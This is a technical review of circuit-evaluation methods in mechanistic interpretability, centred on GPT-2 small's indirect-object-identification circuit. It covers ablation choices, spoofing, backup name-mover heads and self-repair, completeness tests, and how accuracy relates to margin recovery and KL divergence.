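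The other result is from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, in which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They used resample ablation and measured the difference between the two output distributions by KL divergence. Even on ordinary prompts from the task, the IOI circuit sometimes behaved quite unlike the model. Small denominators cannot explain this mismatch, because KL divergence does not divide by the model's margin.

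### What each replacement leaves for the circuit to do

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. The circuit doesn't have to compute any information that the replacement values preserve. The main ablation options for IOI are as follows.

| Replacement outside the circuit | What it still supplies | What remains for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Nothing | Working out that a name comes next and which one, without the usual offsets |
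| Average over ordinary text | Usual offsets | Working out that a name comes next and which one |
| Average over three-name prompts | Offsets, grammar, the expectation of a name | Finding the repeated name and giving the other |
| A single three-name prompt | The same, plus three irrelevant names | The same, despite interference from those names |
| Average over IOI prompts | Offsets, grammar, the fact that some name repeats | Finding which name repeats and giving the other |
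| A prompt with the opposite answer | A full set of signals for the wrong name | Outweighing those signals |

The reference set therefore matters as much as the choice between an average and a single value. An average over ordinary web text removes the information that a name comes next almost as thoroughly as zeros do, while an average over the right templates keeps it. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that behavior as given. They also show that the correct set of connections changes with the type of ablation in small models built to contain a known circuit.

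However, the margin is a poor test of the longer task because it compares only "Mary" with "John". A circuit could have a large margin while giving both names a lower logit than "the". To test whether a circuit also favors names over other words, researchers would need to check the probability of the right name, which averages 49% in the full model. Miller and colleagues did not include zero ablation in their IOI tests, and Wang and colleagues had dropped it because its results were noisy, so neither group gives a zero-ablation score to compare with the 87%.

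*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares zero ablation with the alternatives on IOI, one component at a time. The paper distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model was using, and only this kind of damage shows how much the model depends on the component. Spoofing inserts false information, which may lead later components to treat the prompt as a different prompt, or may conflict with the rest of the model's activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

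To separate the two effects, Li and Janson replaced a component's output with a constant trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. A constant holds no information about the prompt, so deletion is complete, and any extra damage from zeros, averages or random prompts must come from spoofing. They measured damage by how far the output probabilities moved from the full model's. For the median attention head or MLP, the trained constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as an activation from another IOI prompt, and 33% as much as the average over IOI prompts. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

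The published circuit also looks better under this kind of ablation. When Li and Janson used averages, random prompts or prompts with changed names as replacements, they found circuits with fewer connections than the published one and 84–85% less divergence from the model. With trained constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence than the published one. They take this as a sign that other ablations had been penalising the published circuit for spoofing. That is plausible, but a circuit test trains constants for many components together, and their values may make up for parts the circuit lacks. This risk is greater in the version of the method used for *MIB*, which trains the constants to predict the right tokens rather than to match the model, so a circuit could score higher by doing better than the model.

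Spoofing also affected the results for another circuit that Miller and colleagues tested, which Pythia 2.8B uses to tell which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it chose correctly about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport instead, accuracy was 0%, because those activations favoured a particular wrong answer. The circuit on its own also scored 0% under that replacement, so we can't tell from the score whether the circuit lacks the information or has it but is outweighed by the replacement activations.

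### Which choices also affect interchange tests

Interchange intervention accuracy avoids several of these choices. It replaces nothing outside the part under test, so it needs neither zeros nor an averaging set. The score is a percentage of pairs, all weighted equally, so it stays between 0% and 100% and doesn't depend on the order of averaging and dividing.

Interchange interventions still require choosing source prompts. A three-name prompt is a natural replacement in an ablation test but is of little use as a source, because it has no right answer for the swap to produce. Name order matters, as it does for recovery, because it determines whether a swap reverses the position signal as well as the token signal.

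In an interchange test, choosing between heads, connections and positions means choosing the site to swap. Swapping a head's whole output affects more of the model than swapping a few of its connections, as Senthil Kumar did, so researchers need to state the site clearly, for the same reason as in an ablation test.

Interchange tests also involve spoofing. They deliberately make the model treat one prompt as another, which is Li and Janson's first kind. The second kind, in which components carry conflicting information, can still interfere. After a swap, the S-inhibition heads may signal that "Mary" is the repeated name while every other component still carries the information that it is "John", a combination that ordinary text rarely or never produces. A failed swap may therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong site, or that the model handles the conflict in an unusual way.

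In Miller and colleagues' classification, some ablation tests run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore the original activations inside the circuit. This is nearly the same as an interchange with the corrupted prompt as base and the original as source. Miller and colleagues note that the restored signal can then flow through connections outside the circuit. Running the model on the original prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit blocks that flow.

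### Prompts that repeat both names

A recovery above 100% can mean that the ablation removed something that was lowering the model's performance, but prompts in which both names occur twice show that this is not the only possible explanation.

Wang and colleagues designed these prompts to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of the indirect object should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The average margin dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. As a control, they named the subject in the added sentence instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once. The margin was then 3.64, slightly above the original, and the error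 rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

The simple algorithm fails on the first kind of prompt because dropping every name that occurs twice leaves no name to output. The full model still ranks the right name higher about 77% of the time, so it must use some other information. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not analyse this further.

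When run alone on these prompts, the published circuit does far better than the model, although a circuit that implemented only the simple algorithm should do worse. Most of the published circuit's heads keep the functions Wang and colleagues described. The improvement comes from a mechanism called S2 hacking, where S2 is the label for the second mention of the subject.

Wang and colleagues' definition of the circuit suggests how this could work. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads and induction heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the same heads are outside the circuit, so the test replaces their output with an average from prompts that repeat no name. The S-inhibition heads then receive information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. The ablation therefore makes the model process a confusing prompt much like an ordinary one, and the name movers avoid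 "John" as usual.

The percentages can become very large because the full model's margin on these prompts is only 1.23. If the circuit kept its average margin of 3.10 from ordinary prompts, its recovery would be 252% (3.10/1.23). The circuit gets its answers because the test removes the evidence that makes the prompts difficult, which the full model always has. The high score therefore shows that the circuit can give the right name, but not that it describes how the model does so. A researcher might mistake this result for a strong circuit with a few opposing components outside it.

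S2 hacking does not occur on ordinary IOI prompts, so it cannot explain the median score of well over 100% that Miller and colleagues found when they ablated by connection. That score may instead come from removing connections that lower the margin.

The causal model for IOI has a variable for the name to avoid, but when both names repeat, as in these prompts, the rule gives that variable no single value. Unless the researcher extends the algorithm, an interchange test has no predicted answer to compare with the network's, and IIA is undefined. Ablation recovery can still be computed because it needs only two margins. An interchange also leaves the heads at the second "Mary" running, so the model keeps the conflicting information that must be removed for S2 hacking to occur.

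### How far one circuit covers a task

When researchers search for the IOI circuit again on the repeated-name prompts, they find all the heads of the original circuit. The connections overlap by 92% with two mentions of the indirect object and by 85% with three. The added connections come from the extra tokens, which suggests that the model uses a single mechanism for both kinds of prompt and takes more input when the prompt has more tokens.

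In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found less agreement across a wider range of variants. They changed the number of people in the sentence, its syntax, or the type of name, such as using single letters. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to automatically find a circuit made up of the top 5% of the model's connections, then measured the circuit's normalised recovery on 200 other prompts. They then tested each circuit on a related variant and counted it as failing to transfer if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain.

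| Model | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Only three of the 21 IOI pairs transferred in both directions, and none of them were in GPT-2 small. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the four pairs that transferred in neither direction as their best evidence for distinct mechanisms within IOI.

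They also showed that such a mixture can still get a high recovery score. In one experiment with the Llama model, they searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on the box questions, where the specialised circuit scored 0.60. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions. The circuit found on the mixed dataset had combined parts of both specialised circuits. The published IOI circuit could likewise cover more than one mechanism across its 15 templates and two name orders and still recover 87% on average.

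Makou and colleagues also report differences between prompts. Circuits traced for single IOI prompts fall into recurring families, which partly follow the prompt templates. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) emphasises that a component's effect is well defined for a single input, whereas a circuit combines effects across many inputs. In GPT-2 small, changing the sample of prompts, the type of intervention or how the effects were combined led to many different IOI circuits.

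Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches under the same conditions. Connections found only for one frequency range generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also confirmed that the representations were interchangeable by swapping internal activations between prompts with rare and common tokens.

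These findings do not contradict those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the problem's form as well as its vocabulary and relied mainly on failed transfer rather than low overlap between circuits. But they tested transfer by ablation. A circuit found on two-person sentences may fail on three-person sentences because it lacks connections from the third name, even if the model solves both in the same way. An interchange between variants could help test whether it does. A researcher would take the S-inhibition heads' output from a prompt with ordinary names, insert it into a prompt with single letters, and check whether the answer follows the position of the repeated name in the source prompt. If it did, the two variants would share at least the position signal, even if their circuits transferred poorly.

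## Name mover heads: removing them costs little, swapping them changes the answer

GPT-2 small's name mover heads copy the answer to the output. Removing them suggests that they hardly matter, since the margin fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. But when Senthil Kumar swapped the heads' contribution to the output between two prompts, the unmodified model gave the predicted name on 99.5% of pairs, which suggests that they determine the answer. Swapping the earlier S-inhibition step gave the predicted name on 64.5% of pairs.

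### What the model does without its name movers

The three heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head). Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages over three-name prompts, then remeasured each remaining head's effect on the logits. Heads that had contributed little now provided most of the support for the right name. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, opposed the right name less, and 10.7 even began to support it.

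Wang and colleagues labelled eight of the newly important heads backup name movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the subject, and one attends to the subject's second mention and pushes the output away from that name. The researchers guessed that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

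Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of it the backups provide. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, or a third of the original margin. Removing the name movers alone had produced only a third of that loss, and even 0.85 may be too low because other heads could still compensate.

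The backups' response depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. When Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and ranked heads by how much their importance grew, the ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing other trios of heads did similar damage, but the score was 0.40.

In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) removed whole groups of heads to check that the known backup behaviour appeared. A companion paper, *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), reports the figures. On one prompt template, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum, so both groups would look minor if tested only separately.

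The negative name movers hide even more of the name movers' contribution. Across four sentence wordings and both name orders, mean-ablating the name movers lowered the margin by 0.304 when the negative heads were intact and by 2.134 when they were already gone. *Mechanistic Tomography* attributes this to copy suppression, in which the negative heads suppress a name that earlier heads are already copying. Without the name movers, they have much less to suppress. The paper's results for zero ablation imply that removing the name movers raised the margin by about 0.12, so a researcher who used only that test would conclude that the heads slightly hurt performance.

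In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli also removed mixed sets of four to ten heads from the three groups. Adding up each head's separate effect predicted the average change in margin with a typical error of 0.486. Allowing for interactions between the groups reduced the error to 0.395, which is still large.

The effect of removing heads also varies between prompts, so a 5% average loss does not mean that every prompt loses about 5%. In a later test, Erramilli used predicted average effects to choose sets of heads whose removal should lower the margin by 1. The chosen sets had average effects within about 0.29 of that target, but their effects on individual prompts missed it by 1.09 on average.

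### The two tests change different paths

Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' whole outputs, so every later component received the change. Senthil Kumar swapped edges and labeled the test "name-mover → logits". If the swap covered only the direct edges from the name movers to the logits, the later heads still received the name movers' original outputs and had no change to compensate for.

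The two tests may also have used different heads. Senthil Kumar's term "named name movers" could mean only the three main heads or also include the backups. If it includes the backups, the swap also reversed what the backups wrote to the output.

To illustrate how much the path matters with made-up numbers, suppose the margin is the sum of four direct contributions and later heads respond twice as strongly to a full swap as to a removal.

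| Change to the name movers | Name movers | Backups | Negative heads | Everything else | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 | Mary |
| Remove, later heads held fixed | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0.5 | Mary |
| Remove, later heads respond | 0 | +1.7 | 0 | +1.5 | 3.2 | Mary |
| Swap the direct path only | −3.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | John |
| Swap whole outputs, later heads respond | −3.0 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.9 | Mary |

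After a removal, the name movers' output no longer favours either name, which takes 3.0 off the margin. The negative heads then have no copied name to suppress, which restores 1.5. The S-inhibition heads still direct attention away from "John", so the backup heads attend to "Mary" and add another 1.2. Together these changes restore 2.7 of the 3.0 lost.

A swap makes the name movers write "John" as strongly as they had written "Mary", so the margin falls by twice their contribution. On the direct path, no later head responds to the swap and the negative heads keep suppressing "Mary" as strongly as before, so the answer flips easily.

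Removing these three heads tests whether the model needs them, and it can do most of the task without them. This doesn't show what the heads contribute when they are present. The swap shows that their direct output carries a name strongly enough to decide between the two, though this doesn't mean the model needs the heads.

However, the 99.5% is weak evidence for the algorithm. The variable assigned to the name movers is the answer, so almost any group of heads that directly supplied more than half of the margin would pass, regardless of how it selected the name. Senthil Kumar's frozen and condensed circuits scored 98.5% and 99.5% on the same test, so the test barely distinguishes the three versions of the model.

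The last row of the table is the least certain, because it depends on how later heads respond to a swap of the whole output.

### Removal and swapping on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how later components respond to interventions of different strengths. They start with two matched prompts that have opposite answers. Suppose a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ the difference a′ − a. Setting the activation to any value v on the first prompt then gives a dose of

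λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two prompts' activations, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 is a full interchange with the other prompt.

Every standard ablation corresponds to a dose on this scale, but the researcher usually doesn't choose the dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the first prompt, which goes beyond a full swap, and +2 on the second, which strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 if the other prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it doesn't.

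Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution E of a later component r at each dose. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the earlier component had received the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. They found that the contribution follows a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose, and the slope γ measures how strongly r responds to the earlier component. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

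Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments used true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. When tested at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

One experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 prompt pairs at each dose. The two prompts in each pair used the same template with the names exchanged. Ten of the heads studied, including the third name mover, 10.0, were in layers 10 and 11, where they could respond to the change.

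| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
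| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 11.6 is not one of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 did not respond measurably. The response of 11.10 was curved, apparently because it depends on 10.7, which was responding at the same time. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the dose of 10.7, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

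They also calculated the doses that mean ablation gives the two name movers. The median was close to 0 for both, as expected, but the spread was wide. Doses fell outside −1 to 1 for 8% of pairs with 9.9 and 40% with 9.6. On many prompts, mean ablation of 9.6 therefore either strengthens its original signal or pushes it further than a full swap would.

### Whether backups switch on or were active all along

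Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is misnamed. In their account, the counterweights respond to the name movers all the time. While the name movers are active, their signal holds the counterweights' contribution down, so the contribution rises when a researcher removes them. No component switches on in response to the removal, whereas a true emergency backup would stay at its resting level until the loss passed some threshold and then become active.

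The IOI results at intermediate doses support this account. Of 40 averages that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting, only two were more than two standard errors from the predicted line, both for head 10.7. Gong and colleagues' findings also fit reasonably well. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were not dormant, and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. The freezing experiment can't distinguish between the accounts, since both predict that freezing the backups will lower the margin.

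The evidence is much stronger for the negative head 10.7 than for the backups. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0 raises a head's contribution by the size of its slope, which is 0.89 for 10.7. The slopes of the six backups from the original list that could respond total only 0.26, whereas Gong and colleagues found a rise of 1.11 across all eight backups. These figures need not match, because Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and counted only direct contributions to the logits, while Ahmad and colleagues changed two and measured total effects. Still, the small slopes suggest that the dose experiment may have missed part of the backup response.

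The order of the layers also casts doubt on the usual story. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third, so removing the name movers cannot change the output of either backup. The dose experiment gives no sign of a response in these two or in 10.1 and 10.6, which makes four of the eight backups. These four can still matter more after the removal, because later components change how much the backups' output affects the answer.

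Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their intermediate doses test whether the response is smooth, but other smooth curves might fit as well. Leaving out the unmodified model changes which heads pass, and all ten pass if the reference values are chosen differently. Their experiments also do not rule out components that have almost no effect in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

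If the law holds for most later components, a full swap should cause about twice the loss of a removal, since it moves the dose twice as far. The last row of the made-up table relies on this assumption. For the three name movers, a 5% loss from removal would mean a 10% loss from swapping their whole outputs, which would leave most answers unchanged. The 99.5% would then depend on either confining the swap to the direct path or including the backups in it.

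The true-or-false experiments show something similar. Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the answer and swapped their activations completely. Between 43% and 47% of the margin remained, so on average the models still favoured the right answer. A high score for swapping the name movers' direct output therefore doesn't imply that swapping everything they send would also change the answer.

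### How the completeness test exposes redundancy

Plain ablation recovery can miss backups altogether. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them would measure full recovery. Their completeness test catches the omission. For any set of removed heads K, it measures the gap between the circuit C and the full model M:

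incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

If a model has two circuits that can each do the task, a researcher may find only one of them. When K, the set of components to remove, is the whole circuit the researcher found, removing K from that circuit leaves nothing, while the full model without K still does the task using the other circuit. For a complete circuit, the gap in performance between the circuit without K and the model without K should be small for every possible K.

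The name movers are a real example of this. Without them, the naive circuit loses its main source of the right name, while the 26-head circuit still has the backups. Wang and colleagues separately tested whether each head is needed. Removing the three name movers lowered the 26-head circuit's margin from 2.62 to 2.11, and also removing six of the backups lowered it to 0.81.

A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The largest gap found, 3.09 out of a margin of 3.56, came from a search that built sets one head at a time, each time adding whichever head in a random sample of candidates made the gap largest. The naive circuit did about as badly in this search. One of the sets contained name movers 9.6 and 9.9, two induction heads and a previous token head. Another contained no name movers, so the missing redundancy is probably not limited to the final step.

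Gong and colleagues ran a narrower version of the test, comparing how much the circuit and the model lose when the three name movers are removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. When they added the eight heads selected by their method to the circuit without backups, the difference fell to 0.24. Adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, but removing those heads reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response without containing the heads that produce it.

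## Small IOI circuits that give the right name with the wrong margin

A circuit can choose the right name almost as often as the full model while recovering little more than half of the model's margin. Senthil Kumar reports accuracy and margin recovery for condensed circuits in eight language models. In GPT-2 small, a 13-edge circuit gets 96% of IOI prompts right but recovers only 58% of the margin. Both figures come from running the circuit with the same edges closed.

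### Accuracy and recovery in eight models

Senthil Kumar made these circuits with a coarser version of the condensation experiment, which trains a model to do a task through fewer edges. The coarser version treats all the attention heads in a layer as one component, so GPT-2 small has 325 edges instead of 2,041. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical.

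| Model | Edges in circuit | Accuracy | Margin recovery | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13 | 96% | 58% | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 98% | 95% | 0.217 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 95.5% | 58% | 0.067 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4 | 99.5% | 123% | 0.118 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 99.5% | 91% | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 | 98% | 103% | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 94.5% | 57% | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67 | 95% | 81% | 0.089 |

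Accuracy here is the percentage of prompts on which the right name gets a higher logit than the other name. This is task accuracy under resample ablation, not interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because the test does not swap a variable or compare the answer with a causal model's prediction. But like IIA, it depends only on the sign of the margin on each prompt.

The recovery figures are normalised so that 0% is the margin with every edge closed. That margin should be close to zero, because closed edges carry values from a prompt with three different names. In the finer version of the experiment, closing every edge left accuracy between 48.5% and 55.5% in all eight models. Recovery without normalisation should therefore be similar to the normalised figures.

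The accuracies are close together partly because Senthil Kumar selected the circuits by condensation, which limits how far accuracy can fall but not how far the margin can. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures but selects on the margin instead, choosing the smallest circuit that recovers at least 85% of it. Four of the eight circuits in the table would fail a rule like that.

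### From average margin to percentage correct

A normal approximation shows how much margin a circuit can lose before many answers change. If margins are normally distributed across prompts, then

accuracy = Φ( R · μ / σ )

where μ is the full model's average margin, R is the circuit's recovery, σ is the standard deviation of the circuit's margin, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the full model, R is 1. Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with 99.3% of prompts correct. That accuracy puts the average 2.46 standard deviations above zero, so σ is about 1.45.

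If the circuit's margins have the same spread as the full model's, a recovery of 87% gives an average margin of 3.10 and an accuracy of about 98%, and a recovery of 58% gives 2.06 and about 92%. Losing 13% of the margin lowers accuracy by only one percentage point because most prompts start far from the threshold. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a small change can flip an answer near the threshold, while a larger one elsewhere may not.

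The approximation works fairly well for the full model on other prompts. On the prompts that repeat both names, it predicts 80% accuracy from the average margin of 1.23, and the actual accuracy is 76.6%. On the control prompts, which mention the subject three times, it predicts 99.4% from the margin of 3.64, and the actual accuracy is 99.6%.

However, the spread of 1.45 is inferred from the error rate rather than measured. Variengien estimated about 1.1. A normal distribution with that spread would produce errors on only about 0.04% of prompts, so the real distribution probably has more very low margins than a normal one.

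The assumption that the spread stays the same is even weaker. The 13-edge circuit gets 96% of answers right instead of the predicted 92%, which implies a spread of about 1.2. If condensation had multiplied every margin by 0.58, the spread would have shrunk in proportion and no answer would have changed, leaving accuracy at 99.3%. The real circuit falls about halfway between these two cases, although the two studies generated their prompts separately.

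Isolating a circuit can also increase the spread. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the published IOI circuit and circuits from Edge Pruning, an automated method that learns which edges to keep. The table compares their results with the prediction for a spread of 1.45. The "observed" figures are the percentage of the model's correct answers that the circuit reproduces, which is close to accuracy because the model is right on about 99% of prompts.

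| Circuit | Replacement | Recovery | Predicted | Observed | Spread that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed, 13 edges | Single prompt | 58% | 92% | 96% | 1.2 |
| Published, 26 heads | Average | 96% | 99% | 99.5% | 1.3 |
| Published, 26 heads | Single prompt | 64% | 94% | 91.2% | 1.7 |
| Edge Pruning | Single prompt | 100% | 99% | 93.7% | 2.3 |
| Edge Pruning | Average | 149% | Over 99.9% | 98.3% | 2.5 |

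With single prompts as replacements, Edge Pruning's circuit recovers the average margin almost exactly but misses about 6% of the answers the model gets right. The published circuit recovers 36 percentage points less of the margin, but only 2.5 points fewer of those answers. With averages as replacements, Edge Pruning's circuit has a larger margin than the published one but makes more mistakes. A high average margin doesn't prevent errors if the margin varies enough between prompts. Miller and colleagues had already found wide variation in the published circuit.

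### The same arithmetic for interchange tests

An interchange test usually requires the answer to flip. If margins are normally distributed, half the answers flip when the average margin falls to zero. The same assumption gives rough flip rates for the experiments in which Wang and colleagues altered the S-inhibition heads' signals. With a standard deviation of 1.45, reversing only the position signal (average margin −0.99) would flip about 75% of answers. Reversing only the token signal (1.77) would flip about 11%, and reversing both (−3.16) would flip 98% or 99%.

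The same calculation can estimate the average margin from the share of answers that flip. In Senthil Kumar's test of the S-inhibition step, 64.5% of answers flipped in the unmodified model. With the same spread, that corresponds to an average margin of about −0.54, a fall of 115%. Reversing a signal takes away twice its contribution, so the swapped edges would supply about 58% of the margin, not 64.5%.

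This threshold is one reason *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses the fractional fall in the margin as its main measure instead of interchange accuracy. A swap that removes half the margin has a substantial effect, even if it flips almost no answers. If the average margin halved and the spread stayed at 1.45, about 11% of answers would be wrong, but if every prompt's margin halved, the spread would halve too and the error rate would stay at 0.7%.

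### Equal accuracy with a ninefold difference in divergence

Two circuits with the same accuracy can also differ in how closely they match the model's output probabilities. In the finer graph of GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar's 58-edge condensed circuit and 256-edge frozen circuit both get 95% of prompts right, but the condensed circuit's divergence from the original model is 0.056 and the frozen circuit's is 0.50.

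The comparison favours the condensed circuit because it was trained to minimise this same divergence. Its lower divergence is therefore weak evidence that it preserves the original computation, but the two circuits show how much outputs can vary at the same accuracy.

Divergence can't replace the margin either, because it covers every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% and the wrong name about 1%, so half the probability goes to other tokens. Suppose a circuit changes only how it splits the names' combined 50% between them. On a prompt with a margin of 3.56, reducing the margin to 58% of that produces a divergence of only about 0.025, and reducing it to zero produces about 0.29.

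The frozen circuit's divergence of 0.50 therefore probably comes mostly from other tokens. For example, the circuit might give names in general too little probability. Senthil Kumar does not report margin recovery for this pair, so we can't check this directly.

The calculation also suggests why condensation can leave a circuit with a small margin. Once the right name is well ahead, restoring the rest of the margin hardly reduces the divergence, so training does little to restore it. By contrast, the Llama-3.2-1B circuit recovers 95% of the margin but has the largest divergence of the eight.

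### Sentence-processing circuits with ratios of 3.48 and 0.07

Recovery can be even further from 100% while the circuit's parts still have the effects researchers expect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies garden path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong grammatical structure. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, with a full stop in place of the comma.

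Hanna and Mueller's circuits consist of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects and set the others to zero, except those in the earliest layers. They then measured how much of the model's preference between the two continuations remained, as a normalised ratio.

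| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller concluded that the circuits lacked important features, and they did not claim to have found the full mechanism. They thought the 3.48 probably meant that many features with negative effects were missing. When they lowered the cut-off for including features, the ratio slowly approached 1, though not steadily. It took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma to get close, too many to interpret by hand.

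The averaging may also have inflated the 3.48. Hanna and Mueller averaged the ratios for individual sentences, with only 24 sentences of each type. A few sentences with small denominators could raise the average considerably, as they can for IOI.

They argued that the most influential features were still enough to answer their questions, such as whether the models use grammatical information at all. To test this in Pythia, they turned up features that detect subjects, turned off features that detect objects, and made a related change to features for clause structure. This reversed the model's usual preference on the "signed the bill" sentences, and the opposite changes reversed it on the "knew the song" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The results held on a larger set of nearly 16,000 sentences.

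Hanna and Mueller set the features to fixed values instead of copying them from another sentence, so these are not interchange interventions. But they support a similar claim, that changing these features changes the model's choice in the expected direction. The low ratios suggest that the features don't account for the whole preference.

A reversed preference can be misleading too. On the "knew the song" sentences in Gemma, the intervention raised the probability of the full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. The full stop was now far more likely than "was", but Hanna and Mueller note that other continuations had probably become more likely than either. A test that compares only these two tokens would count this as a success, even though neither is likely to come next.

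### When the answer is enough

Accuracy is enough if the claim is only that a circuit can choose the right name. The 13-edge circuit supports that claim for the adapted model despite its small margin. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers right-or-wrong measures suitable for confirming a hypothesis, but less so for exploring a model. These measures can hide a component whose effect is too small to change the answer. They can also make one component among many look decisive because its contribution happens to be the one that changes the answer.

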